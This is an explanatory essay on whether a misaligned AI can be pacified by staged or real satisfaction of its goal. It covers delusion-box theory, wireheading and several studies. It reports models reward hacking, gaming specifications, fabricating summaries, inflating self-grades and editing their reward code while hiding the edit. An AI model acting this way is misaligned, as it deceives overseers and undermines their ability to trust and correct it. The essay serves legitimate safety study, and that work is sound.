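# Can an AI be safely pacified by letting it believe its goal is achieved?

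## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

An artificial intelligence is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Most work on this problem tries to give AI systems better goals or to contain the systems whose goals are bad. Pacification is a less familiar approach that leaves the AI's goals unchanged and tries to make it harmless by making it content. If an AI stops pursuing a goal once the goal is achieved, or once it believes so, people might protect themselves by achieving the goal for it or by convincing it that the goal has been achieved.

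The worry behind the proposal comes partly from theory. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that advanced systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive to get reward, acquire unintended goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to pursue those goals. Some evidence also comes from tests. Researchers have documented models lying, hiding their capabilities, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people in simulated scenarios, though CSIS cautions in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that many of the most alarming cases come from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour.

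A simple example is an AI whose only goal is for one particular car to be red. It comes from *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue against pacification, because they think even this AI could find ways to spend more effort on making sure the car is red and protecting the paint. The example's simplicity also makes it useful for explaining the proposal.

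### Goals, beliefs and rewards

The AI wants the car to be red in the sense that it picks actions because it expects them to lead to a red car. It need not feel anything, and "content" means only that its goal no longer gives it a reason to act. The AI uses its beliefs to predict the outcomes of each action and its goal to rank those outcomes.

Decision theorists combine the two in the notion of expected utility. A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009). An ideal agent weighs each outcome's number by the probability it gives that outcome, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the AI assigns 1 to a red car and 0 to a car of any other colour. It can paint the car itself, with a 90% chance of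 a good result, or book a body shop, with a 97% chance:

- painting the car itself: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90
- booking the body shop: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97

So it books the shop. Now someone shows it a news story about a fire at the shop, and its estimate for that option drops to 20%. It will paint the car itself, and it will do so whether or not there was a fire. Its goal is exactly what it was before. Alignment research mostly tries to change the utilities in a sum like this one, whereas staged success leaves them as they are and changes the probabilities. (Trained AI systems contain no such tidy table, so the theory describes an ideal that they may approach more or less closely.)

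The same calculation shows why a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that values only playing and winning chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and its utility function gives no penalty for hurting the person who tries. An AI that wants a red car is in the same position while the car is still blue. It isn't hostile to people, but they might switch it off or hide the car, and they have money it could use to buy paint.

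A modern AI acquires a goal like this through training rather than having it written in by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program or a human rater gives each thing the system does a numerical score, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a company trains a painting robot this way, always on the same test car and always with an order for red. The robot might end up with the goal of filling orders correctly, as the company hoped, but its goal might instead be to make that one car red, or to make the inspection camera register red. In training, the robot would behave the same way and earn the same reward with any of these goals, so the company couldn't tell from the scores which robot it had built.

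The story includes a camera because some physical device has to produce the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, depends on a sensor or a set of transistors, which a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with. A robot that cares only about the camera's reading has a signal-directed goal, meaning one that an observation, score or reward satisfies regardless of its cause. The AI in the car example has a world-directed goal, so a red picture of a blue car doesn't satisfy it, even if the AI doesn't know that the car is blue.

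### Achieving a state and keeping it

"Wants the car to be red" is ambiguous in a way that matters for pacification. The AI may want the car to become red once. Its goal would then stay achieved even if a vandal sprayed the car blue the next morning. Or the AI may want the car to become red and stay red, in which case it could fail on any later day.

An AI that wants to make a car red gets a utility of 1 if the car is red at any time and 0 if it never is. An AI that wants to keep the car red might get one unit of utility for each day the car is red. At the end of the first day the car is red, the first AI already has the most utility it can get, while the second has one unit and could get thousands more if the car stays red.

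*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it will fail if someone turns it off before the coffee arrives. Once it has delivered the coffee, that reason is gone. Omohundro's chess robot always has another game to win, so its reason to stay on never goes away. Pacification most naturally suits goals that can be completed, like fetching coffee. A goal of keeping something in existence can be completed only if it has an expiry date.

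### Three ways to content the AI

People could stage the success, for example by feeding the AI doctored camera images, showing it a red car of the same model with the same number plate, and sending it a receipt from the body shop. If the staging is convincing enough, the AI reaches believed success, meaning high confidence that the car is red, while the real car is still blue. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), describes a machine that builds a virtual world in which its task is complete and then places itself inside. Staged success is similar, except that people build the world and the AI does not know about it.

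Staged success differs from wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward directly, without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The introductory site AISafety.info describes a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied it is. Wireheading raises the counter from inside while the goal remains unmet. In staged success, the AI reasons as usual and draws the conclusion its evidence supports. In both cases, the hope is that the AI will become inactive. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI then stopped doing anything, and Yampolskiy reports a view that machines able to counterfeit their own reward would no longer be driven to do anything useful. That would be a bad outcome for someone who bought the machine to do work, though someone afraid of it might welcome the inactivity.

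Some related schemes aim only to make the AI doubt that its world is real. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an AI that thinks developers simulate systems like it many times before they build a real one. Such an AI should conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and so subject to an off-switch it cannot reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi proposes that the people running the simulation reward a well-behaved AI with ten planets in the real universe. The AI only has to think that good behaviour might be rewarded, not that it has already achieved its goal.

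A different approach is to give the AI a goal that it can meet in full, and then let it succeed. Such a goal is satiable, meaning that more resources add nothing once the agent has met it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the human need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile canisters. In the red car example, somebody would paint the car.

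Designers could also choose the satiable goal themselves. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer develops a version in which shutdown is the primary goal and useful work comes second. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the inner one weak enough that any capability that would worry them is enough to break out of it, and just outside it they place a button that shuts the AI down. An AI too weak to reach the button does its work, while one strong enough to be dangerous breaks out and presses it. Conitzer thinks the button has to work. If it did nothing, the AI might gather resources to make certain that it had really pressed it, or press it repeatedly "just to be sure". A working button avoids this problem in a way few other kinds of success can,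 because the AI is no longer running and so can't doubt that it succeeded.

The remaining approach is to make the AI indifferent to what happens later. A myopic AI cares only about results within a short period, such as the current episode (one bounded run of a task that training scores as a unit). It might want the car to be red until midnight tonight. It would not object if someone resprayed the car in the spring, so it would have no use for a plan that takes ten years to work. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* offers some formal support. It proves theorems about agents that have a shutdown button, and finds that the less patient such an agent is, the less it will sacrifice to influence whether anyone presses the button.

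### The argument in four premises

The case for staged success has the most to assume, because it relies on a false belief. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. People can bring the AI to believe that it has succeeded, and can keep it believing so.
2. The belief ends the pursuit.
3. No other aim takes over.
4. The deception costs less than it saves.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the AI is harmless as long as it believes its goal is achieved. The proposal is worthwhile only if premise 4 also holds.

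Premise 1 requires both producing the belief and maintaining it. Producing it may take only an afternoon. Maintaining it requires that the AI never find evidence of the deception, such as a passer-by's photograph of a blue car or an email between the people who staged the scene. This holds even for an AI that wants the car to become red only once, because although nobody can undo a real success, the AI can discover a fake one at any time. It would then return to its old goal, knowing that people around it had deceived it.

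Premise 2 can be explained in terms of expected utility. If the AI is certain that its goal is met, the probability of success is 1 whatever it does, so every action has the same expected utility. (An AI that is merely very confident still has a little to gain.) A tie permits any action, so the premise also assumes that an AI with nothing to gain will stop. At least one program has behaved like that. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries, could revise its own rules. Yampolskiy recounts that it came to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. If an AI wants to keep the car red, the staged evidence must also persuade it that the car will stay red without any help.

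The red-car AI satisfies premise 3 by stipulation, because it has only one want. A trained system may have many. It might want the car to be red and also want a high score on its next task, more computing power, or something nobody has thought to look for. The premise allows for other wants, but requires them to be too weak, or too easily met, to lead to harm once the AI believes its main goal is achieved.

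For premise 4, let *p* be the chance of serious harm if people do nothing, *q* the chance if they stage the success, and *L* the size of the loss. Staging is worthwhile if what people spend and lose by doing it is less than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. When *L* is a catastrophe, even a small reduction in risk can justify an expensive performance. But *q* has to include the chance that the AI sees through the deception and becomes more dangerous, and people may lose more than the money spent on cameras and paint. A contented AI may stop working. Lenat wanted discoveries from Eurisko, so when it spent nights idle, he moved the code that judged its success out of its reach. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally in If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that a screwdriver stops turning screws when its owner puts it down, but harder tasks require more initiative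 from an AI. Deception may also damage trust if later AIs learn what people did to earlier ones.

Actually giving the AI what it wants changes premises 1 and 4. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Alex Mallen, calls this satiation and proposes it for wants that developers can easily meet, such as a wish for a high score from a grader. Under satiation the belief in premise 1 is true, so honest evidence supports it and developers don't have to maintain a deception. The AI may still doubt it because, as Mallen notes, developers have so much control over what an AI sees and believes that it could reasonably suspect them of having planted any given belief. Developers therefore still need to make themselves credible to the AI, but they can work on this openly, for instance by keeping their promises even in experiments.

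If developers actually satisfy the AI's want, premise 4 depends on how hard the want is to satisfy instead of how hard the deception is to carry out. Painting one car red is easy, but keeping it red for a thousand years is hard, and Mallen counts wants that depend on distant places or the far future among those that are hard to satisfy. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants, which it may be unwilling to reveal, and they may still get less work out of an AI that already has most of what it was working for. However, the AI has no trick to uncover, and Mallen expects that satisfying its want honestly will set a cooperative precedent that makes later AIs more willing to trust the people they deal with.

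## Goals about the world and goals about a signal

Whether people need to deceive an AI to pacify it depends on what its goal is about. If the painting robot wants only a red reading from the inspection camera, the company can hold a sheet of red card in front of the lens while the robot watches. The robot gets what it wants without being deceived. If the robot wants the car itself to be red, the card pacifies it only as long as it mistakes the card for the car.

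| What people do | An AI that wants the camera to register red | An AI that wants the car to be red |
|---|---|---|
| Show the camera a red card, openly | Succeeds | Still has a blue car and knows it |
| Show the camera a red card, secretly | Succeeds | Believes it has succeeded, until it finds out |
| Paint the car while the camera is unplugged | Fails | Succeeds, though it may need convincing |

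According to *Defining AI wireheading*, an AI wireheads only relative to some goal other than the measurement it manipulates. An AI that was only ever supposed to move the measurement is following its objective, so "faking success" is the wrong description of the left-hand column. The robot with the camera goal has done well by its own standard, even though it has let down the company, which wanted red cars.

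*Agents over Cartesian World Models* lists four things a goal can be about: an agent's actions, its observations, the states of its environment and its own internal states. If an AI's goal were about an internal state, such as *being confident* that the car was red, a successful lie would give it exactly what it wanted. The AI in the red car example instead wants a red car, and confidence matters to it only as a guide to whether it has one.

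Designers usually want an AI to have goals about the world, but they have to teach those goals through signals. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it examples. The AI receives only pixels from a webcam, but the designers want its goal to be about the fruit that caused them. More examples may not teach the AI the intended goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an ideal agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to show that they like some state of the world, it may conclude that they liked the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

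Greater intelligence could make the signal more attractive to an AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI trained by reward to a bear that does tricks for fish. A simple bear associates the trick with the fish, but a cleverer one realises that it can take the fish without doing the trick. That argument concerns an agent that already cares about reward, and only experiments can settle whether trained systems care about it.

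### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could write its own observations. They modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that a short program can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying where a goal leads when the agent isn't limited by ability.

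At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau put a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation, the box runs a small program on it, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes this program as part of each action, along with a command to the world. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. If the agent replaces it with one that always outputs a picture of a red car, the agent will see a red car from then on, whatever is in front of the camera.

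The agent isn't told about the box, so it has to discover by exploring that some of its actions change what it sees without changing the world. Let *P* be the probability it currently assigns to a box existing.

The box stands for any means of manipulating one's own inputs, including ordinary ones. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. In effect, the bug has pacified the car, and a person could have done the same on purpose with a GPS spoofer.

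### What four agents do with it

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

The **reward seeker** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and wants to maximize the total over a fixed number of future steps. It can use the box to set the reward to 1 at every step. While it is unsure whether the box exists, it has to compare two options. Let *r* be the average reward it expects from ordinary work if the box exists but it leaves the box alone.

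- using the box: at least *P* × 1 = *P*
- not using it: at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1

The first line counts the attempt as worth nothing if there turns out to be no box. The second assumes that, in a world without a box, ordinary work would earn a perfect score. Both assumptions favour honest work. Even so, the box is better as soon as

*P* > *P* × *r* + 1 − *P*

Moving the terms in *P* to the left gives *P* × (2 − *r*) > 1, or

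*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is about 67% sure that there is one. If it averages 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. These are the latest points at which it switches. If honest work yielded *r* whether or not a box existed, the agent would switch as soon as *P*, its probability that the box exists, passed *r*, which is 50% in the first case. Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that exploration can bring *P* as close to 1 as you like. So any reward seeker that averages less than the maximum reward from honest work ends up using the box.

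The **goal seeker** gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Its name is misleading, because Ring and Orseau define its goal on observations alone. The goal might be to see an open tin of paint, then a wet red door, then a finished red car, whether or not any car is painted. The box can show it those three images in three steps, while fetching the paint, sanding the bodywork and doing the rest of the job might take eight.

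- using the box: at least *P* × 1/2³ = *P*/8
- painting the car: at most 1/2⁸ = 1/256

The agent chooses the box when *P*/8 > 1/256, or *P* > 1/32, so a suspicion of about 3% is enough. In general, the threshold is 1/2 to the power of the number of steps the fake saves. Here it saves five, and since each step halves the value, a reward from the fake is worth 32 times as much. If the real job took four steps instead of eight, the agent would need to be 50% sure. The threshold is this low largely because Ring and Orseau made the agent so impatient. A more patient one would need a higher *P* before it gave up on the paint.

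The **prediction seeker** scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that always outputs the same thing is ideal for this. The agent also makes fewer mistakes while learning that the box exists than while learning how the complicated world behind it works. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box to block out the world as soon as it thinks a box is more likely than not to exist.

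The **knowledge seeker** wants its experience to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The box is no good for that, because it can only return what the agent wrote into it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent may try the box but will not keep using it, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. (They present all of this as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems.)

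The box cuts some of these agents off from the world more than others. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. The reward seeker has to forge only its reward signal, so it gets the reward it seeks and stays well informed. Ring and Orseau argue that if its surroundings can alter its code, it acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

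Everitt and colleagues find a related trade-off. When an agent and its reward mechanism share a camera, faking the picture deprives the agent of information it may need later, which restrains it somewhat. With separate inputs, the agent keeps that information, so the incentive to fake grows. They illustrate the shared case with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the area. Two special squares let it stick pictures of diamonds or rocks onto its lens. It gets the highest possible reward by sticking on four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

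To pacify three of these agents, people could simply give them a delusion box and tell them truthfully what it does. The agents would have no deception to discover later, so people would not need to maintain the false belief that the first premise requires. The knowledge seeker would refuse the box, but it too values only its record of experience. It would therefore value invented observations as fully as real ones, provided that somebody else wrote them and made them rich enough to keep it learning.

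### Scoring a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's agents all have goals that concern only their own history of actions and observations. Hibbard's reply describes how to build an agent with goals about its environment. The agent first infers a model of the environment from everything it has done and seen, then computes utility from the state of that model.

Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He judges that they are reasonably happy, and this pleases him even though he isn't observing them. A film on television gives him false observations, but because he knows it is a film, he uses them to update his picture of a make-believe world, not the real one.

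One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a lamp that is either on or off. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state and gets one unit of utility if it is right. It also has a switch that lets it dictate what it sees. An agent that scored its guesses against its observations would flip the switch, make the observations match every guess and collect 1 each time. Hibbard's agent scores its guesses against the lamp in its model. With the switch off, it can be sure of three steps out of four and has to guess the other at random, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. Turning the switch on would make it lose track of the lamp and be right only half the time, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

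In Hibbard's other example, the agent must use two things it observes to infer a third that it never observes directly. At every step there is a 1% chance that the pattern breaks, so old knowledge becomes outdated and the agent again does better by keeping its observations accurate.

The agent refuses because the history it reasons from includes its own actions. If it has switched on the box, it knows that its own action caused the pictures, so it doesn't count them as evidence. Hibbard stresses that a utility function that ignored actions couldn't discount the pictures. The red-car AI would reason the same way about taping a red photograph over its camera. Its model predicts that the camera would show red but the car would still be blue, and the AI places no value on a blue car.

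Everitt and Hutter's (2016) *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the contrast with a game of chess. A judge issues a true score of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The score then passes through a "self-delusion function", which represents the condition of the agent's sensors. Working sensors leave the score unchanged, and rigged ones turn every score into 1. A reward agent maximises the function's output, so it rigs the sensors. A utility agent maximises the value of the position on the board, which doesn't depend on the sensors' output, so it gains nothing by rigging them.

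Everitt and Hutter also propose a hybrid agent that learns its utility function from rewards. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterward match the rewards predicted by its beliefs about the true utility function. A sensor stuck at 1 would break this match, so the agent may not rig its sensor that way. In their small simulation, with twenty states and rewards from −3 to 3, the reward agent always chose a delusion that gave it a reward of 3, while under most settings the hybrid's rule allowed it only states with accurate sensors.

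The phrase "about the world" can mislead, because sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter give a utility function that takes the complete state of the world as its input and still favours delusion, because it assigns utility based on the sensor's output in that state. A goal about the world, in the sense that matters here, has to concern something beyond the sensor, such as the paint.

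These results are encouraging for designers who want an agent that does its job, but they don't cover every agent with a goal about the world. Hibbard says that he has two examples and no general proof. In his approach, designers must describe what they want before the agent has learned anything, and that description may not match anything in the model it learns. If the environment is fully predictable and the agent has already learned it, further observation adds nothing to the agent's utility, so it loses its reason to avoid the box, though it gains no reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues add that the component that turns beliefs into reward must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit it by adopting beliefs that the component misinterprets. General theory is also recent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend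 AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, and believe they are the first to do this rigorously.

### Refusing a delusion and being fooled by one

Staged success might still work on an agent like Hibbard's. His result concerns what the agent chooses, and people who stage a success don't ask the agent to choose anything.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how this difference applies to people. Tomasik (2014) adapts it into a machine that makes you believe that you, your family and the world are all perfectly happy when they aren't. Most people would refuse to enter, because they care about their families and know the machine wouldn't help them. But Tomasik observes that if someone hooked them up anyway, they wouldn't be troubled, because they would think the world was perfect. Their values would be the same as when they refused, but they would now be relying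 on false beliefs instead of true ones.

The red-car AI is in the same position. It would never tape a photograph over its own camera, because it would remember having done so. But if someone else replaces the camera feed overnight, the AI has no such memory. In the morning it sees a red car and updates its model in the ordinary way. Its utility function then gives the model a high score, although the car is actually blue. This happens even when every part of Hibbard's design works as intended.

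No utility function can remove this weakness, because an agent has only its history as evidence. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. If a painted car and a perfect staging of one would give the AI exactly the same history, it will believe and do the same things in both cases.

The AI may still not be convinced. Suppose that before looking, it thinks there is a 60% chance that the body shop has painted the car, a 20% chance that people have faked the paint job, and a 20% chance that it will see a blue car. Seeing red rules out only the last of these. The probability of a real paint job rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and the probability of a fake rises to 25%. The AI would have the same suspicion if the car really were red. A perfect fake is therefore exactly as convincing as a real paint job, but neither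 may be very convincing to an AI that expects tricks.

Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent's sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, and they note that their theorem does not guarantee that nobody else will wirehead the agent. An engineer who wants a working chess player can reasonably set that possibility aside, but pacification consists of someone else feeding the agent false signals. The formal work on delusion therefore neither rules out staged success nor shows that it would work.

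The distinction suggests which AIs would resist being deceived. A world-directed AI that wants a car to be red judges in advance that being fooled while the car stays blue would be a failure, like any other future with a blue car. If it expects the deception, it has a reason to guard its camera or find a second one. Hibbard suggests that agents like his may want to increase their ability to observe the world, and Tomasik expects them to take great care not to corrupt their own beliefs. A signal-directed AI has no such objection to a false picture, as long as the picture is red. So the AIs that people would have to deceive have a reason to protect themselves against deception.

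Even a successful deception may have side effects. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), a short note, points out that an agent with an inaccurate model can fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. An AI with a false belief about one car will use that belief wherever it seems relevant, including in work that people still want it to do.

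The company can't tell from the training scores whether its robot wants the reading or the car. Secretly changing the camera feed could work on either robot, because it would supply the signal to one that wants the reading and might fool one that wants the car. Openly offering the red card is honest and takes less effort, but it works only on a robot that wants the reading. If the robot cares about the car, the offer also shows it that people are willing to put false pictures in front of its camera.

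## What trained systems treat as success

A 2017 project had the same problem as the painting company. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human judgements instead of a hand-written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, a program infers a reward function that would explain the choices, and the agent trains on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Another robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

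The robot's behavior showed that it fooled its judges, but not that it wanted to please them. It might have wrongly believed it had succeeded, if something in its controller treated overlapping shapes in the image as a grasp. It might also have wanted the score. Most likely, the controller was too simple to have anything worth calling beliefs or wants, and just repeated movements that had scored well.

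These possibilities look the same on video, but the robot would react differently in each if somebody openly gave it full marks. Like the red card shown openly to the camera, full marks would satisfy a robot that wants the score but not one that is mistaken, which would try again as soon as it saw the gap between its gripper and the object. A robot with only a habit would keep putting its gripper in front of the camera, because it doesn't want the marks. So pacifying an AI with a signal works only if the AI wants the score, and catching an AI fooling its grader doesn't show that it wants the score.

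### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an AI that learns from reward need not end up wanting reward, though many people expect it to. On this account, reward strengthens whatever processing in the AI led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing wrappers, grip and the position of the bin, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but its training has never strengthened a thought about getting reward, so it has no motive to seize the button. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

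Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as hard for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people want other things.

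Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms always end up at the behaviour with the highest reward, provided the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau built on, is by contrast a reward maximiser by definition. Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its own reward but doubts that trained systems resemble it.

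The essay also gives a test for a "reward optimizer", which is whether the system reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the car example, a reward optimizer would choose the red card in front of the camera over the red paint on the car.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without a model of the world, and allows that intelligent agents may have a weaker, secondary desire for reward. He also says he had not yet analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a language model. That gap has become important because today's systems are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating AIs before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about the grader can therefore arise early and be strengthened whenever they lead to reward.

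In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on generated documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's AI, often engages in reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting high reward in ways that violate the intent of a request. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest of a series of test models, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the share of responses with reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Documents claiming that Claude never hacks lowered the hacking rate to 3.5% but also raised reward-seeking reasoning to 2.2%, probably because some of them explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of the worst behaviour and left smaller traces of the rest. A model can therefore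 learn from text to take reward into account, which Turner's rubbish robot could not do.

Anthropic's older *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model trained to cheat would go on to tamper with its reward. Researchers rewarded the model for increasingly blatant cheating, from echoing a user's politics to ticking off unfinished items on a checklist, then gave it access to the code that set its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of them. A model that hadn't been trained to cheat never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The result is slight evidence against Turner, because the model tampered without being trained to do so. But it also supports his view, because the model left its reward alone more than 99.8% of the time, even though it had learned to cheat and knew it was in training.

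### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models a much easier way to reach the signal. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

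- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and its own grade is the reward.

Africa and Ting prove that an ideal reward maximiser would always give itself full marks under Selfgrade, however bad its answer. Honest work earns less than the maximum, which is also why Ring and Orseau's reward seeker chooses the delusion box.

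When Llama wrote summaries under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under Control. The gap between grade and accuracy peaked at about 0.92 for summaries and was about 0.20 for film reviews.

The Honest condition separates mistaken grades from grades inflated to earn reward. Even when the grade didn't affect the reward, the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55. This looks like a mistake about success, though some of it may come from the metric, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text and can mark down a good summary for its wording. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, this overrating was close to zero or negative. Tying the grade to the reward increased the overrating of summaries by about another 0.37.

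Even that part doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Training that reinforces high grades for 500 rounds will produce high grades, whether or not the model understands what they are for. Turner's account and the rival one both predict this inflation. A guaranteed full score also didn't reliably stop the models from doing the work. Llama mostly abandoned its task, but Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

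### Offering a way out

Larger models game their instructions in more varied ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't intend. In one, a customer service bot has to give every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link with rude customers than with friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a third, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and the grading program checks only that each summary exists and has the right format.

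Every leading model tested, all from 2025, gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most and the two Claude models least. To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after it learned to reason through this method. The later model gamed more in every pair, by a relative 32% to 170%. Averaged by type of task, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of this training consists of coding problems, which suggests that models carry over rewarded behavior most strongly to tasks that resemble their training. Letting models reason for longer raised the rate only slightly.

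The most telling result for pacification comes from three settings where the assigned task is impossible to do properly and the researchers tried giving the model an explicit alternative. In the empty-file setting, they told the model to leave out any task it couldn't do. The rate of fabricated summaries then fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which dropped to 7%.

The checking program still gave zero to any model that handed in too few summaries, and the model could still read in the prompt that the program would run. A model that cared above all about the program's verdict should have kept inventing the missing summary, but almost none did. Most of the fabrication therefore seems to have happened because the model had an impossible job and no approved way to decline it. This inference isn't certain, since a model could take the new instruction as a hint about what the real graders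 want.

In the two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, and the model can end the session without submitting anything. Having this option reduced gaming less there than in the sales setting. Across the three settings combined, it strongly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, while the other models gamed about as much or slightly more. Telling models outright not to use a particular exploit brought invalid sales close to zero but also made less difference in the coding settings.

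### Separating the grader from the developers

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that cares about the grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

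Researchers train the model on thousands of generated memos, articles and transcripts that treat a chosen claim about the grader's preferences as true. They use this method, called synthetic document finetuning, because capable models tend to suspect a test when the prompt states those preferences directly. The documents describe only what the grader and others prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

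The researchers' early attempts taught one preference at a time and failed. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts writing them, it might be trying to get a high grade, or it might have inferred that users like them too. One test model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law called for comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

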